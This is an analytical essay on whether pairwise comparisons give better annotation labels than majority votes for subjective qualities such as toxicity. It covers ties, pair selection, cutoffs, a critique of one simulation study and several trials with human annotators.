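Annotators sometimes can't tell which of two comments is more toxic. Studies of examination standards have usually made judges choose anyway, and some told them to toss a coin if necessary. Bramley explains that this is because judges differ in how similar two pieces of work must be before they call them equal, so a "same" option brings back a kind of personal threshold. If the "same" category is wide enough, a study will almost certainly find no differences.

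Projects that allow ties commonly count each one as half a win for both items. *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings* (2026) takes this convention from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare the answers of anonymous chatbots. In the Elo example, a tie would move about 4.5 points from comment A to comment B, so ties bring ratings closer together. *Argument Quality Assessment with Large Language Models* (2026) instead enters each tie as two comparisons, one won by each item, which gives a tie twice the weight of an ordinary result. Some extended versions of the Bradley–Terry model estimate the chance of a tie.

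Whether a tie should pull two ratings together depends on why it happened. In Narimanzadeh and colleagues' simulation, allowing some ties made the labels more accurate, but the simulated annotators declared a tie only when two items seemed close in strength. Real ties may have other causes. *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) examined about 160,000 comparisons of chatbots, of which 30–40% were ties. Chatbots with similar ratings tied hardly more often than those with very different ratings. Ties were 37% more likely when the user's request was very easy, presumably because both chatbots answered it well. Ignoring ties when updating ratings improved predictions of later results, including ties, by an average of 0.5% to 3%, depending on the rating system.

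That improvement is small and may not carry over to toxicity, because two comments usually have nothing in common, whereas two chatbots answer the same request. But a similar problem could arise if annotators call two comments equal because neither seems toxic, even though one is slightly ruder.

### Which pairs to compare

A set of 1,000 comments contains 499,500 possible pairs, far too many to compare, but the number of comparisons needed for good scores grows much more slowly than the number of pairs. In *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs*, Licht, Sarkar and colleagues (2025) used a dataset of 3,499 statements from US congressional hearings. Its annotators had made 38,348 comparisons, which is under 1% of the possible pairs, but each statement appeared in about 22 comparisons on average.

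The pairs must connect all the items. If annotators compare sports comments only with other sports comments, and political comments only with political ones, the data contains no evidence of which group is more toxic. An Elo program would still produce ratings, but both groups would keep the same average even if every political comment were vicious and every sports comment friendly, because each comparison moves two ratings by equal amounts in opposite directions. Licht and colleagues point out that preference data has this gap by design, because annotators only compare answers to the same request.

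Even when a chain of comparisons connects all the items, the Bradley–Terry model has a unique best solution only if a chain of wins leads from every item to every other, as the American mathematician Lester Ford showed in 1957. *CoArena* (2026) states the same condition for its ratings of AI agents. If a comment wins every comparison, raising its score always improves the fit, so the estimate grows without limit. As Bramley says, it's impossible to tell from the data whether such an item is just off the top of the scale or far beyond it. Programs often deal with this by adding a small penalty for extreme scores, but the item's score then depends partly on the penalty.

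Choosing pairs at random is simplest, but it wastes comparisons on the many pairs with an obvious winner. In the Bradley–Terry model, the information in a comparison is proportional to *p* × (1 − *p*), where *p* is the chance that one item wins. This product is 0.25 for an even pair, 0.09 if one item wins 90% of the time, and about 0.01 if it wins 99%. Many selection methods therefore pair items that currently have similar scores. A *Swiss tournament*, for example, does this in rounds, pairing items with similar results so far.

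In *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment*, published in November 2025, Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos compared several methods in a simulation. They gave 100 items true scores, had simulated annotators choose between them, with some ties, and measured how closely each method's estimates correlated with the true scores. With about 550 comparisons, the Bradley–Terry model with random pairs did better than Elo ratings with random pairs, and a Swiss tournament did better than both. The best method was their own, Swiss InfoGain, which picks the pairs whose results are hardest to predict. The Bradley–Terry model needed more than 17,500 random comparisons to overtake it. They describe this as an 86% gain in efficiency.

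It is unclear how many comparisons Swiss InfoGain used. One passage implies about 550 and another gives just under 2,500, and the 86% matches the larger number. If the larger number also applies to the first test, Swiss InfoGain had over four times as much data as the other methods in that test. It is also unclear how inconsistent the simulated annotators were. The printed formula uses *e* where Elo's uses 10, so an item with a 400-point lead would have only a 73% chance of winning, but the text gives about 90%. With more than 15,000 comparisons, a Borda count over all pairs, which just counts wins, did better than Swiss InfoGain. That would require annotators to compare every possible pair three times, which few projects could afford.

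Other simulations also favour selected pairs, but their results differ on how best to select them. *Optimal Pairwise Comparison Procedures for Subjective Evaluation* (Webb and Picinali, 2025) tested six methods on sets of 8 to 32 simulated sounds. Methods that paired items with similar scores generally beat random pairs, while repeated knockout tournaments did no better than random pairs and sometimes did worse. When annotators were very inconsistent, simple pairing by score could beat a more sophisticated method that calculated the expected information. *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model* (Jayasinghe, Walton and colleagues, 2026) also found that the best method depended on the amount of noise. All of these simulations gave each item one true score, so they don't show how well the methods work when annotators mean different things by "toxic".

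Selecting pairs also has drawbacks. Random pairs can go out to annotators all at once, but a Swiss tournament needs each round's results before it can pair items for the next. Selection can also make scores look more reliable than they are, a warning that Jayasinghe and colleagues attribute to Bramley. Suppose every annotator answers by tossing a coin. In the second round, first-round winners are compared only with each other, and so are the losers. The only comparisons between the two groups are from the first round, which one group won entirely, so the model places the groups far apart. Later rounds gradually mix them, but until then the scores appear to show real differences where none exist.

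### The missing cutoff

The three annotators at the start would have made the same choices if the comments had strengths of 11, 12 and 13, or −3, −2 and −1. All three annotators would call the first set toxic, and none would call the second set toxic. Comparisons therefore can't show whether 5% or 50% of a forum's comments are toxic. The Bradley–Terry model has the same limitation, because adding 10 to every score leaves all the predicted chances unchanged. To get definite numbers, a program has to set one item's score to zero or make all the scores add up to zero. In the second case, zero is the average score for that set of comments.

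Narimanzadeh and colleagues turn scores into yes-or-no labels using either zero or the median as the cutoff. A median cutoff labels half the items positive, regardless of how many actually qualify. In Wulczyn and colleagues' dataset of Wikipedia comments, majority vote labelled 11.7% as attacks. A median cutoff would have labelled about 44,000 more comments as attacks.

Some uses of the scores don't need a cutoff. A reward model only has to give the better answer a higher score, and moderators who can read 500 comments a day can start with the 500 highest scores. A platform that deletes toxic comments automatically, or a researcher who wants to know how common they are, has to get a cutoff from something other than the comparisons.

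One way to set a cutoff is to use *reference items*. The dataset's makers pick a few comments that they consider just barely toxic, and annotators compare other comments with them. A comment counts as toxic if annotators usually judge it more toxic than the reference items. The annotators' own thresholds still don't affect the labels, but the threshold of whoever chose the reference items now applies to the whole dataset. *JP-TL-Bench* (2026), a test of translation between Japanese and English, compares each new system only with a fixed set of reference systems, so the new system's score doesn't change when others are added or removed.

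The cutoff for labelling a comment "toxic" can also come from a small number of yes-or-no votes. Suppose nine people vote on each of 200 randomly chosen comments and a majority finds 10% of them toxic. The dataset's makers can then label the top 10% of the ranking "toxic". The standard error of that share is about two percentage points, so the right figure is probably between 6% and 14%. They could instead set the cutoff at the score where half of the voters say "toxic".

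These votes reintroduce personal thresholds, but they cause fewer problems here than when each comment gets its own small panel. With separate panels, a strict panel may label a mild comment toxic while a lenient one labels a worse comment harmless. With a single cutoff, if a comment is labelled toxic, so is every comment that the comparisons rank as more toxic. If the voters are stricter than the people whose opinion the label should represent, the cutoff will be too low for every comment, but choosing different voters could correct this without new comparisons.

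Researchers met the same problem when English exam boards used comparisons to check whether their standards matched. The studies could show that one board's work at a grade boundary seemed better than another's, but not how many marks the difference was worth. Bramley calls this the most serious problem in practice and blames the design of the studies, which had mostly used only work at the boundary. He recommends including work with a range of marks, so that researchers can link the comparison scale to the mark scale. Bramley and Oates also describe adding work from earlier exams to keep standards the same from year to year. A platform could do the same by mixing some of last year's labelled comments into this year's comparisons. This would carry the old cutoff over to the new comments, along with any bias in the votes that set it.

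## Whether comparison beats majority vote: the simulation and its premises

Narimanzadeh and colleagues argue that comparisons produce better labels than majority votes, at least for subjective constructs such as toxicity. Their main evidence is a simulation in which artificial annotators both vote on items and compare them. The researchers set the true strength of every item, so they could count how many labels each method got wrong, which is impossible with real comments. But the results depend on how they made the artificial annotators behave.

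### How the simulation works

The right answer in this simulation is how strongly the average person perceives the quality in an item. Narimanzadeh and colleagues liken this to the US Supreme Court's approach to obscenity, which since 1957 has relied on how an "average person" applying community standards would judge the material.

They created 512 items, which could stand for comments. The items' true strengths follow a bell curve around 0 with a standard deviation of 1. An item is truly positive if its strength is above 0, so about half of them are. Three settings control the behaviour of the 100 annotators:

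- *Ambiguity of perception.* Because annotators weigh an item's features differently, their perceptions of it vary around its true strength with a standard deviation of 0.5. An annotator's perception of a particular item never changes.
- *Diversity of thresholds.* The annotators' personal thresholds vary around 0, also with a standard deviation of 0.5.
- *Ambiguity of comparison.* An annotator calls two items equal if they seem less than 0.5 apart.

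For the voting method, three randomly chosen annotators say whether each item exceeds their threshold, and the majority answer becomes the label. This takes 1,536 votes. For the comparison method, randomly chosen annotators compare random pairs of items, and a program turns their answers into Elo ratings. Items rated above zero get a positive label.

The researchers compared the methods by F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of positive labels that are correct with the share of truly positive items the method finds. They then changed one setting at a time and averaged the results over repeated runs.

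### What the simulation found

Comparisons had the clearest advantage over votes when annotators' thresholds differed a lot. The advantage grew with the spread of thresholds even when the numbers of votes and comparisons were equal. This follows from the design, because simulated annotators don't use a threshold when comparing two items. The simulation shows how much accuracy votes lose when thresholds differ, but not whether real annotators' thresholds affect their comparisons.

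The two methods tied in two other tests when they had equal numbers of tasks. In one, annotators perceived the same item very differently. In the other, up to 90% of annotators were spammers who answered at random. Comparisons did better only when they outnumbered the votes, by up to twelve to one. At that ratio, there were three votes and 36 pairwise comparisons per item, so each item appeared in 72 comparisons.

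Narimanzadeh and colleagues defend this by saying that majority vote is capped at three votes per item unless somebody pays for more, and that paying for more does not scale well. But the extra comparisons also cost money, and dataset makers do sometimes buy more votes. The Wikipedia project on personal attacks collected at least ten per comment. In one test, where thresholds varied widely, the researchers gave majority vote up to 13 votes per item. Comparison still did better with the same number of tasks, though by a smaller margin. The researchers report no similar test for ambiguous perception or spam, so the simulation doesn't show whether extra comparisons are better than extra votes in those cases.

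Ambiguity of comparison affects only the comparison method, since voters never see two items together. A moderate amount of it improved accuracy, because a tie correctly pulls the ratings of similar items together. Comparisons were most accurate when annotators called items equal if they seemed less than 0.8 apart. At that threshold, with the other settings unchanged, about 39% of random pairs would be ties. At a threshold of 2, about 79% would be ties, and accuracy fell.

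In explaining that fall, the paper mistakenly says that at a setting of 2, annotators can't tell an item in the third percentile from one in the 97th. On the bell curve the researchers describe, those items are about 3.8 apart, so annotators would usually distinguish them. A gap of 2 separates the 16th percentile from the 84th. The error doesn't affect the general finding that some ties help but too many hurt.

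### How many comparisons a dataset needs

Narimanzadeh and colleagues also ran their simulation with between 2,048 and 32,768 items and found that the number of random comparisons needed for a given F1 score grew in proportion to *N* log *N*, where *N* is the number of items. Increasing the number of items from 1,000 to 2,000 would therefore require about 2.2 times as many comparisons, although the number of possible pairs would roughly quadruple.

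They also ran a test with people, using 41 Twitter conversations related to climate change. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk read two conversations at a time and chose the one whose participants disagreed more, or said the two were equal. Two workers judged each of the 820 possible pairs, which gave 1,640 judgements, and no worker made more than 50. The most controversial conversation was an argument about whether masks work. One of the least controversial was about snow in New York.

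This test did not compare the two methods, because nobody voted on the conversations. The researchers treated the Elo ratings from all 1,640 judgements as the truth and measured how well smaller random samples of the same judgements reproduced them, so a high F1 score means only that a sample agrees with the full set. Narimanzadeh and colleagues acknowledge that measuring people's true average perception would have required a much larger study.

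The human data are also weak evidence for the growth rate, because the samples contained only 25 to 40 conversations. Over that range, the number of comparisons would increase 1.8-fold under *N* log *N* growth, 1.6-fold under proportional growth and 2.6-fold under growth with the square. The simulation's largest set of items is 16 times the size of its smallest, so the increase would be 22-fold under *N* log *N* growth and 256-fold under growth with the square. These two are easy to tell apart in the simulation, and the difference between them is what matters for the cost of a large dataset.

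Comparison still takes considerable money and time. Narimanzadeh and colleagues estimate from the Twitter data that 1,000 conversations would need about 16,000 comparisons to reach an F1 score of 0.8. At the $0.20 they paid per comparison, this would cost $3,200. The median time per comparison, based on reviews from eight workers, was 44.5 seconds, so the work would take about 200 hours. Collecting three votes on each conversation would take 3,000 tasks, and workers would read only one conversation per task.

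Nobody seems to have published a replication of the simulation. *Pairwise Comparison for Bias Identification and Quantification* (2025) describes a later simulation, also with noisy and biased annotators, but it was designed to find cheaper ways of collecting comparisons.

### The argument behind the simulation

Narimanzadeh and colleagues also give general reasons to expect comparisons to do better. Their argument has four steps:

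1. The label should reflect the average perception in a population, and people's perceptions of an item form a single peak around that average.
2. Majority vote discards the judgements of outvoted annotators, which moves the result away from the average.
3. Pairwise comparison discards no judgements.
4. Comparisons therefore estimate the average more accurately, and are less likely to enlarge a bias that annotators share.

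Assuming a single peak is reasonable if an annotator's perception is the sum of many small, unrelated reactions, because such sums tend to follow a bell curve. It is less reasonable if one feature dominates, such as a slur that some readers take as a joke between friends and others as an attack. The researchers acknowledge that perceptions can have more than one peak and leave this for future work.

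When people's perceptions of a comment don't form a single, symmetrical peak, neither majority vote nor comparison reliably finds the average. Suppose 20% of people perceive a comment's toxicity as 3 and the other 80% perceive it as −0.5. The average is 0.2, so the comment should get a positive label. A majority vote with many voters would label it negative, because 80% of people place it below the cutoff of zero. Comparisons would also label it negative, because on the simulation's settings it would win only about 46% of them against random opponents, and its Elo rating would fall below zero. The people who find it very toxic choose it over almost every other comment, but each of their choices counts as only one win. Comparisons therefore give strong feelings somewhat more weight than votes do, but not in proportion to their strength.

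The claim that comparison discards nothing is therefore too strong. Comparison keeps every annotator's choice, but each choice records only which item seemed stronger, not by how much. Cutting the ratings at zero to get yes-or-no labels discards more information, because items rated 5 and 500 get the same label. Narimanzadeh and colleagues point out that researchers could use the ratings directly, and so their own test probably understates the value of comparisons.

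The simulation also makes the cutoff easy to choose, because half the items are truly positive. If only 11.7% were positive, as in the Wikipedia data on personal attacks, even a perfect ranking would have an F1 score of 0.38 when cut at zero. A three-vote majority would score about 0.7 if annotators' thresholds were centred on the higher cutoff that separates the 11.7% from the rest.

### A fairer opponent than three votes

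The fact that majority vote ignores outvoted annotators cannot explain why comparisons scored higher in the simulation. If the researchers had kept the fraction of yes votes for each item and given a positive label to items with more than half, the labels would have been exactly the same as under majority vote. Keeping the fraction only helps people who use it as a score.

Numerical ratings are a better test of the information that voting discards. Suppose each simulated annotator reported how far an item seemed above or below their own threshold, and the researchers averaged three such ratings. They could also correct for strict and lenient annotators by subtracting each person's average rating, based on about 15 items. The table gives approximate F1 scores for these alternatives, calculated from the simulation's published settings. Narimanzadeh and colleagues do not report these scores.

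| Method | Thresholds identical | Usual spread (0.5) | Wide spread (2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of 3 votes | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.70 |
| Majority of 13 votes | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.80 |
| Average of 3 ratings | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.72 |
| Average of 3 ratings, corrected for strictness | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

Replacing three votes with three ratings adds only one or two points, so discarding the outvoted annotator does little harm here, and differences in thresholds do much more. These differences are random error in this simulation, because the thresholds average out at the correct cutoff and each item gets a different random panel. More votes therefore reduce the error, but even 13 votes per item do not remove it when thresholds vary widely.

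Correcting the ratings for each annotator's strictness nearly eliminates it. When thresholds had their usual spread, comparisons tied with three votes, so they probably also scored around 0.86. A wider spread would not have changed their score. In this idealised setting, corrected ratings would do slightly better than the same number of comparisons, and annotators would read half as many items. Most of the benefit of comparisons comes from removing differences in strictness, which correcting the ratings can also do.

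Real annotators can't report their perceptions so precisely. They usually have a five-point scale, and they may use it inconsistently. The simulation also assumes that people compare two items by judging each one separately and picking the higher. Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014), in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, found evidence against this. For each of seven tasks, they gave 100 people on Mechanical Turk either questions with numerical answers or the same questions as comparisons. People who estimated the distances between pairs of cities put consecutive pairs in the wrong order 46% of the time. Those who only said which distance was longer were wrong 17% of the time. If people compared by first estimating both numbers, their comparisons shouldn't have been so much better.

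Comparisons had the lower error rate in all seven tasks, but a single comparison also gives less information than a number. Shah and colleagues therefore worked out how error should shrink as more judgements come in. For ratings, the average squared error per item is

(number of items × variance of one rating) ÷ number of ratings

The error for comparisons behaves in the same way, growing with the number of items and shrinking with the number of judgements. The better method therefore depends on how noisy each kind of judgement is, not on the size of the dataset. A later paper, *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2015), reaches the same conclusion.

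The theory doesn't establish exactly how much less noisy comparisons have to be. Shah and colleagues could only calculate upper and lower limits for the error, and the upper limit is at least 400,000 times the lower one. They recommend that researchers collect a few judgements of each kind on items with known answers and measure the noise directly. This works for distances between cities but not for toxicity, which has no known answers.

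Their data show why the noise in each kind of answer is worth measuring. The researchers repeatedly took five people from each group and estimated the true values from their answers. For city distances, the average squared error was 0.17 with comparisons and 0.33 with numerical answers. For the number of spelling mistakes in a paragraph, where comparisons were only slightly less noisy, the errors were nearly equal, at 0.36 and 0.35. Comparisons still gave the better ranking in both cases.

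### The cost of reading two items

A comparison takes more work than a vote because the annotator has to read two items instead of one. The simulation gave both methods 1,536 tasks, which required 1,536 readings for voting and 3,072 for comparison. If reading takes most of the time, 768 comparisons take as long as 1,536 votes. The methods tied on ambiguous perception and spam when they had equal numbers of tasks. Since comparison does worse with fewer tasks, it would probably have done worse than majority vote on both if reading time had been equal.

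How long a comparison takes in practice depends on the task. *Data-Driven and Participatory Approaches toward Neuro-Inclusive AI* (2025) describes a session where participants helped design a way to label language hostile to autistic people. Comparing two sentences took them twice as long as rating one on a scale. Annotators also agreed least when comparing sentences and most when making a two-way choice about each sentence.

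In all seven tasks that Shah and colleagues tested, by contrast, the comparison version was faster, with median times 27% to 73% shorter. The largest saving was for spelling mistakes, where people needed 144 seconds to compare paragraphs but 525 seconds to give a number for each. Counting every mistake is slow and often unnecessary for deciding which of two paragraphs has more. A yes-or-no vote on toxicity requires no counting, so comparisons are unlikely to save as much time there.

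Comparison sometimes takes longer than rating mainly because it requires more judgements, not because each one is slower. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (Zhao, Lin and colleagues, 2026), 15 experts judged 150 Chinese paintings by both methods. Each expert rated 50 paintings from one to five, then compared 612 pairs of the same paintings. A comparison typically took 21 to 28 seconds and a rating 12 to 46 seconds, so the time per task was similar. But with twelve times as many comparisons as ratings, the comparisons took about 108 hours in total and the ratings about 7.

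The experts did agree more when they compared than when they rated, scoring 0.80 versus 0.70 on a measure of agreement between rankings where 1 is perfect. But comparing may not have been the best use of their time. The ranking from one expert's comparisons took about seven hours of work and correlated at 0.86, on average, with the ranking from all five experts' comparisons. The ranking from three experts' ratings took less than an hour and a half and correlated at 0.91 with the ranking from all five experts' ratings. The two correlations use different reference rankings, so they don't show which method was closer to the truth, but someone with a fixed budget could afford many more raters than comparers.

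Zhao and colleagues also checked an assumption in the simulation by Narimanzadeh and colleagues, whose artificial annotators always judge an item the same way unless they are spammers. When the experts judged some pairs of paintings a second time, they gave the same answer 78% to 93% of the time, depending on the expert. Comparisons of paintings therefore contain some random error that the simulation leaves out. Ratings would contain such error too, so it isn't obvious which method the omission favours.

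### Why the measured bias fell

Narimanzadeh and colleagues also tested what happens when annotators share a bias. They gave each item a 50% chance of having a feature that should not affect its label, such as a Black person's face in the profile picture. The annotators perceived items with this feature as weaker by 0.78 on average, and 95% of annotators lowered these items by more than 0.5. The researchers measured bias as the average difference between the predicted and true labels, using only items with the feature. This bias was much smaller for comparisons than for majority vote. They concluded that majority vote inflates bias and comparison does not.

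Most of this difference probably comes from the cutoff. Elo ratings always average zero, because whatever one item gains another loses. Lowering half the items by 0.78 lowers the average of all items by 0.39, and the zero point of the Elo ratings moves down with it. Annotators who vote still compare each item with their own thresholds, which don't move.

The effect on the labels follows from the bell curve. The percentages below, like the figures for ratings, are calculated from the published settings. They leave out random error.

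| | Positive, with the feature | Positive, without it | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| True labels | 50% | 50% | 0 points |
| Fixed cutoff, as in voting | 22% | 50% | 28 points |
| Cutoff at the average, as in Elo | 35% | 65% | 30 points |

Among items with the feature, the share of positive labels is 28 points too low with a fixed cutoff and 15 points too low with the Elo cutoff, so the bias as the researchers measured it is about half as large with the Elo cutoff. But with the Elo cutoff, the share is also 15 points too high among the other items, an error their measure leaves out. The gap between the two kinds of item is about the same size with either cutoff.

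These figures fit the published results if the researchers coded negative labels as −1 and positive ones as +1. The calculation gives 0.15 and 0.28 for labels coded as 0 and 1, and the −1/+1 coding would double both numbers. The axis of the published chart runs from 0.20 to 0.50. The researchers don't say which coding they used.

Majority vote slightly enlarges the bias in this simulation. With the usual amount of random error, the gap between the two kinds of item would be about 24 points with one vote per item, 26 with three and 28 with an unlimited number. With comparisons, the gap would approach 30 points as their number grew. Averaging numerical ratings and lowering the cutoff by 0.39 would give the same percentages as Elo ratings, so the smaller measured bias doesn't depend on asking people to compare.

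The apparent improvement also depends on how common the feature is. If only 5% of items had it, the average would fall by just 0.04. About 23% of items with the feature would get a positive label, compared with 22% under a fixed cutoff, so comparisons would have almost no advantage even on the researchers' own measure. Some features are likely to be rare in most datasets, such as mentions of a particular religious group in comments.

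## What trials with human annotators show

Real annotators may prefer the longer of two answers, or the one they see first. Simulations usually leave out these habits, so several researchers have had people both rate and compare the same items. These trials measure how often annotators agree, how well their judgements recover an order known in advance, and how long the work takes.

Agreement between annotators is the easiest thing to measure because it doesn't require knowing the correct answers, but it can rise while accuracy falls. Suppose annotators see many pairs of comments and pick the more hostile one in each. In every pair, one comment mentions a religious group and the other is slightly more hostile. Unbiased annotators pick correctly 60% of the time, so any two of them agree 0.6² + 0.4² = 52% of the time. If all the annotators instead share a bias against the group and pick the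 comment that mentions it 80% of the time, agreement rises to 0.8² + 0.2² = 68%, while accuracy falls from 60% to 20%.

### Agreement between annotators

Four trials compared agreement under the two methods. In *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment* (2025), Song, Riley and colleagues had 18 professional translators judge machine translations. Eight judged translations from Chinese to English, and ten judged translations from English to German. In the first set-up, the translators saw one translation at a time and marked every error with its type and severity, which gave each translation a score. In the second, they marked errors the same way but saw two translations of the same text side by side. In the third, they only said which of the two was better, and whether it was much better. The same three translators judged each translation in all three set-ups.

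Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, used 720 conversations from a dataset published by the AI company Anthropic, each with two possible chatbot answers. They recruited 33 computer science students, who scored each answer from 1 to 5 and, at a different time, said which of the two was better. Two students judged each conversation.

In *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments*, Minni, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked eight people how well captions described images. Each person rated ten captions, compared ten pairs of captions for different images, and compared ten pairs for the same image. In the fourth trial, Zhao and colleagues had experts rate Chinese paintings from 1 to 5 and then compare them. The experts judged five qualities separately, including composition and brush technique.

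All four trials converted ratings into choices to measure agreement the same way for both methods. An annotator who gave one item a 4 and another a 3 counted as having chosen the first. The table shows the results on scales where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. The trials used different measures, so only figures in the same row are comparable.

| Items | Choices implied by ratings | Direct comparisons |
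|---|---|---|
| Chinese–English translations | 0.22 | 0.24 |
| English–German translations | 0.23 | 0.24 |
| Chatbot answers | 0.38 | 0.40 |
| Chinese paintings | 0.31 | 0.37 |
| Captions for different images | 0.69 | 0.85 |
| Captions for the same image | 0.69 | 0.78 |

Comparisons did better in every row, but only barely in the first three. Song and colleagues report that neither side-by-side set-up significantly increased agreement among their translators. Dsouza and Kovatchev found no evidence that comparisons produce better data than single scores.

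Converting the ratings also removed differences in strictness, the problem that comparisons are supposed to solve. In Zhao and colleagues' trial, the strictest expert's average rating was 2.30 and the most lenient expert's was 3.65. If two such experts put the same paintings in the same order, the conversion would count them as agreeing perfectly. But if a dataset's makers averaged the original ratings, and different people had rated different paintings, the gap in strictness would affect the scores. The table therefore shows whether people order items more consistently when they compare them, but not how much harm differences in strictness do.

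The conversion can also make ratings look worse than they are. When translators marked errors one translation at a time, only about 7% of pairs ended in a tie, compared with 16% to 19% when they chose between the two directly. If two translations are equally good but a translator notices one more small error in the first, the second scores better and counts as chosen. If another translator notices an extra error in the second instead, the two translators count as disagreeing.

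Song and colleagues' results suggest that seeing two translations together matters more than choosing between them. Agreement was highest when translators marked errors in two translations side by side, at 0.25 for Chinese and 0.36 for German. When both German translations contained the same error, translators marked the same words in both 79% of the time if they saw the two together, and 45% if they saw them separately. For English translations of Chinese texts, the figures were 68% and 27%. The trial's main weakness is that the translators did the one-at-a-time work in 2023 for another project and the rest in 2024, so their habits may have changed in between. The researchers also left out every Chinese text judged by one unusual translator, which reduced the number of passages from 377 to 220.

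Comparisons had a clearer advantage with the paintings. Zhao and colleagues ranked the paintings from each expert's comparisons, and these rankings correlated with the group's consensus at between 0.777 and 0.923. Rankings from the same experts' ratings correlated at between 0.714 and 0.870. However, for each quality, a painting appeared in about 24 of an expert's comparisons but received only one rating, so the comparisons averaged out more random error. The figures in the table are fairer because they use single judgements about the same pairs. The experts also always rated the paintings first and compared them after a two-day break, so they already knew every painting when they made the comparisons.

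The caption trial had the largest differences but was also the smallest. The pairs of captions for different images were easy to judge, with an average quality gap of 2.57 points on a five-point scale, according to earlier ratings. The ten captions that people rated were only about 1.4 points apart on average. The pairs of captions for the same image are fairer to compare with the ratings, since their average gap was 1.16 points. Only four of the 80 answers about these pairs went against the majority, so two people gave the same answer 90% of the time on average, compared with 85% for ratings. Four more dissenting answers, each on a different question, would have lowered the 90% to 80%.

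*Best-Worst Scaling More Reliable than Rating Scales* (2017), an older study that used averages across annotators, also favoured relative judgements. In best-worst scaling, annotators see a few items, usually four, and pick the ones with the most and the least of a quality. With the same number of annotations, this gave more reliable scores than a rating scale for how positive or negative words and phrases are, especially with five or fewer annotations per item. But picking the best and worst of four items settles five of the six possible pairs, and it requires reading four items instead of one. The extra reading takes little time with words and short phrases, but could take much longer with long comments.

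Changing the question can change a person's answer as well as how often annotators agree. In Dsouza and Kovatchev's trial, a student's ratings and direct choice gave the same result 60% of the time, counting "no preference" as a possible result. Two different students using the same method agreed almost as often, 54% of the time with ratings and 59% with comparisons. Some of this may be ordinary inconsistency, since people also change their answers when asked the same question twice. The instructions deliberately left "quality" undefined, so students may also have considered different things in the two tasks. Only about a quarter of the conversations that caused strong disagreement under one method did so under the other.

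### Recovering a known order

To test how accurately people rank items, researchers need to know the correct order. *JudgmentBench* used the language model Claude Opus 4.6 to write answers to 30 legal tasks, such as rewriting a contract clause in a client's favour. The researchers told the model to write each answer at one of three levels, "intermediate", "good" or "excellent", which set how deep, precise, complete, clear, decisive and nuanced it should be. Then 51 American lawyers with a median of ten years' experience judged the answers. For each task, a lawyer either scored three answers against a rubric written by legal experts or compared the answers in all three possible pairs.

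In a single comparison, annotators chose the answer from the higher level 66.9% of the time. Rubric scores put two answers in the intended order 54.2% of the time, counting ties as half. The gap between the two methods was much larger when the researchers pooled all the judgements on each task to rank the three levels. The rankings from comparisons had an average correlation of 0.908 with the intended order, against 0.150 for those from rubric scores. An average of about 0.9 would result if 24 of the 30 tasks were ranked perfectly and the other six had two neighbouring levels swapped.

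Pooling accounts for much of the 0.908, and an individual lawyer's comparisons were much less reliable. About 17 lawyers compared each pair of levels on each task. If each lawyer is independently right 66.9% of the time, a majority of 17 is right about 93% of the time.

Pooling helped the rubric scores far less, probably because the rubrics measured something other than the differences between levels. On about three quarters of the individual criteria, answers from two different levels received the same number of points. A criterion that gives points for mentioning a filing deadline can't distinguish two memos that both mention it, even if one explains the consequences much better. Pooling scores from more lawyers would only give a more precise estimate of the rubric's own ranking. The trial therefore shows that these rubrics detected these differences poorly, and a rubric that scored depth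 and nuance directly might have done much better.

The intended order is also only what the researchers asked the model to produce, so an answer written to be "excellent" isn't necessarily better than one written to be "good". When another model, GPT-5.4, compared answers from these two levels, it chose the "excellent" one 69 times out of 100. The researchers had kept the differences small so that comparing wouldn't be too easy. Even a perfect judge might therefore have disagreed with the intended order in some cases.

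Tasks with factual answers don't have this problem. In the tests by Shah and others described earlier, comparisons gave more accurate results for city distances but not for spelling mistakes.

Some results without human judges favour scores. In computational experiments on ranking language models, Levtsov and Ustalov (2025), in *Confidence and Stability of Global and Pairwise Scores in NLP Evaluation*, found that overall scores gave more reliable rankings than comparisons did. Comparisons were better at identifying strong models that had low overall scores, but needed more data when ties were common. Licht and colleagues used language models as annotators, and found that comparisons gave better measurements than asking a model for a score from 1 to 9, partly because the models' scores clustered on a few numbers. But averaging the nine possible scores, weighted by the probability the model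 gave to each, usually worked as well as comparisons or better. Human annotators don't supply such probabilities, so this result may not apply to them, but it suggests that ratings are weak partly because they force a judgement into a single number.

### Longer answers and first positions

An "excellent" legal answer was typically about twice as long as an "intermediate" one, and a judge who always chose the longer answer would have matched the intended order 99.3% of the time. The lawyers matched it much less often, so they weren't choosing by length alone, but length could still have influenced them.

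*JudgmentBench* brought back 12 of the lawyers for 300 more comparisons. These kept each "excellent" answer but replaced its weaker rival with a new version that was longer than the excellent one. The lawyers chose the excellent answer in 70.3% of the original pairs but in only 43.7% of the new ones.

The researchers estimated the effect of length by assuming that being longer had helped the excellent answer as much as being shorter now hurt it. The effect is then half the fall:

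(70.3 − 43.7) ÷ 2 = 13.3 percentage points

The midpoint between the two results, 57.0%, is the estimated rate at which lawyers would have chosen the excellent answer if both had been equally long. About two thirds of the original advantage over chance is therefore associated with length. The estimate is imprecise because there were only 12 lawyers, and the share of the advantage unrelated to length could be anywhere from 6% to 57%.

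A rate of 57% isn't far above the 54.2% for rubric scores. But the follow-up didn't include rubrics, and their scores may also have benefited from length, since a longer answer has more chances to meet each criterion. A preference for length isn't always a bias, either. A longer legal memo may cover more exceptions, and the longer versions of the weaker answers may have gained useful content. The follow-up does show that much of the lawyers' success depended on length and quality going together. Chatbot developers can't rely on that, because a model trained on such preferences can learn to write longer answers without making them better.

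Annotators may also favour whichever item they see first. Suppose they choose the first of two equally toxic comments 60% of the time. If everyone sees the comments in the same order, the first will score about 70 Elo points higher. Adding annotators would make this estimate more precise without removing the error. Randomising the order for each annotator cancels out the effect on average.

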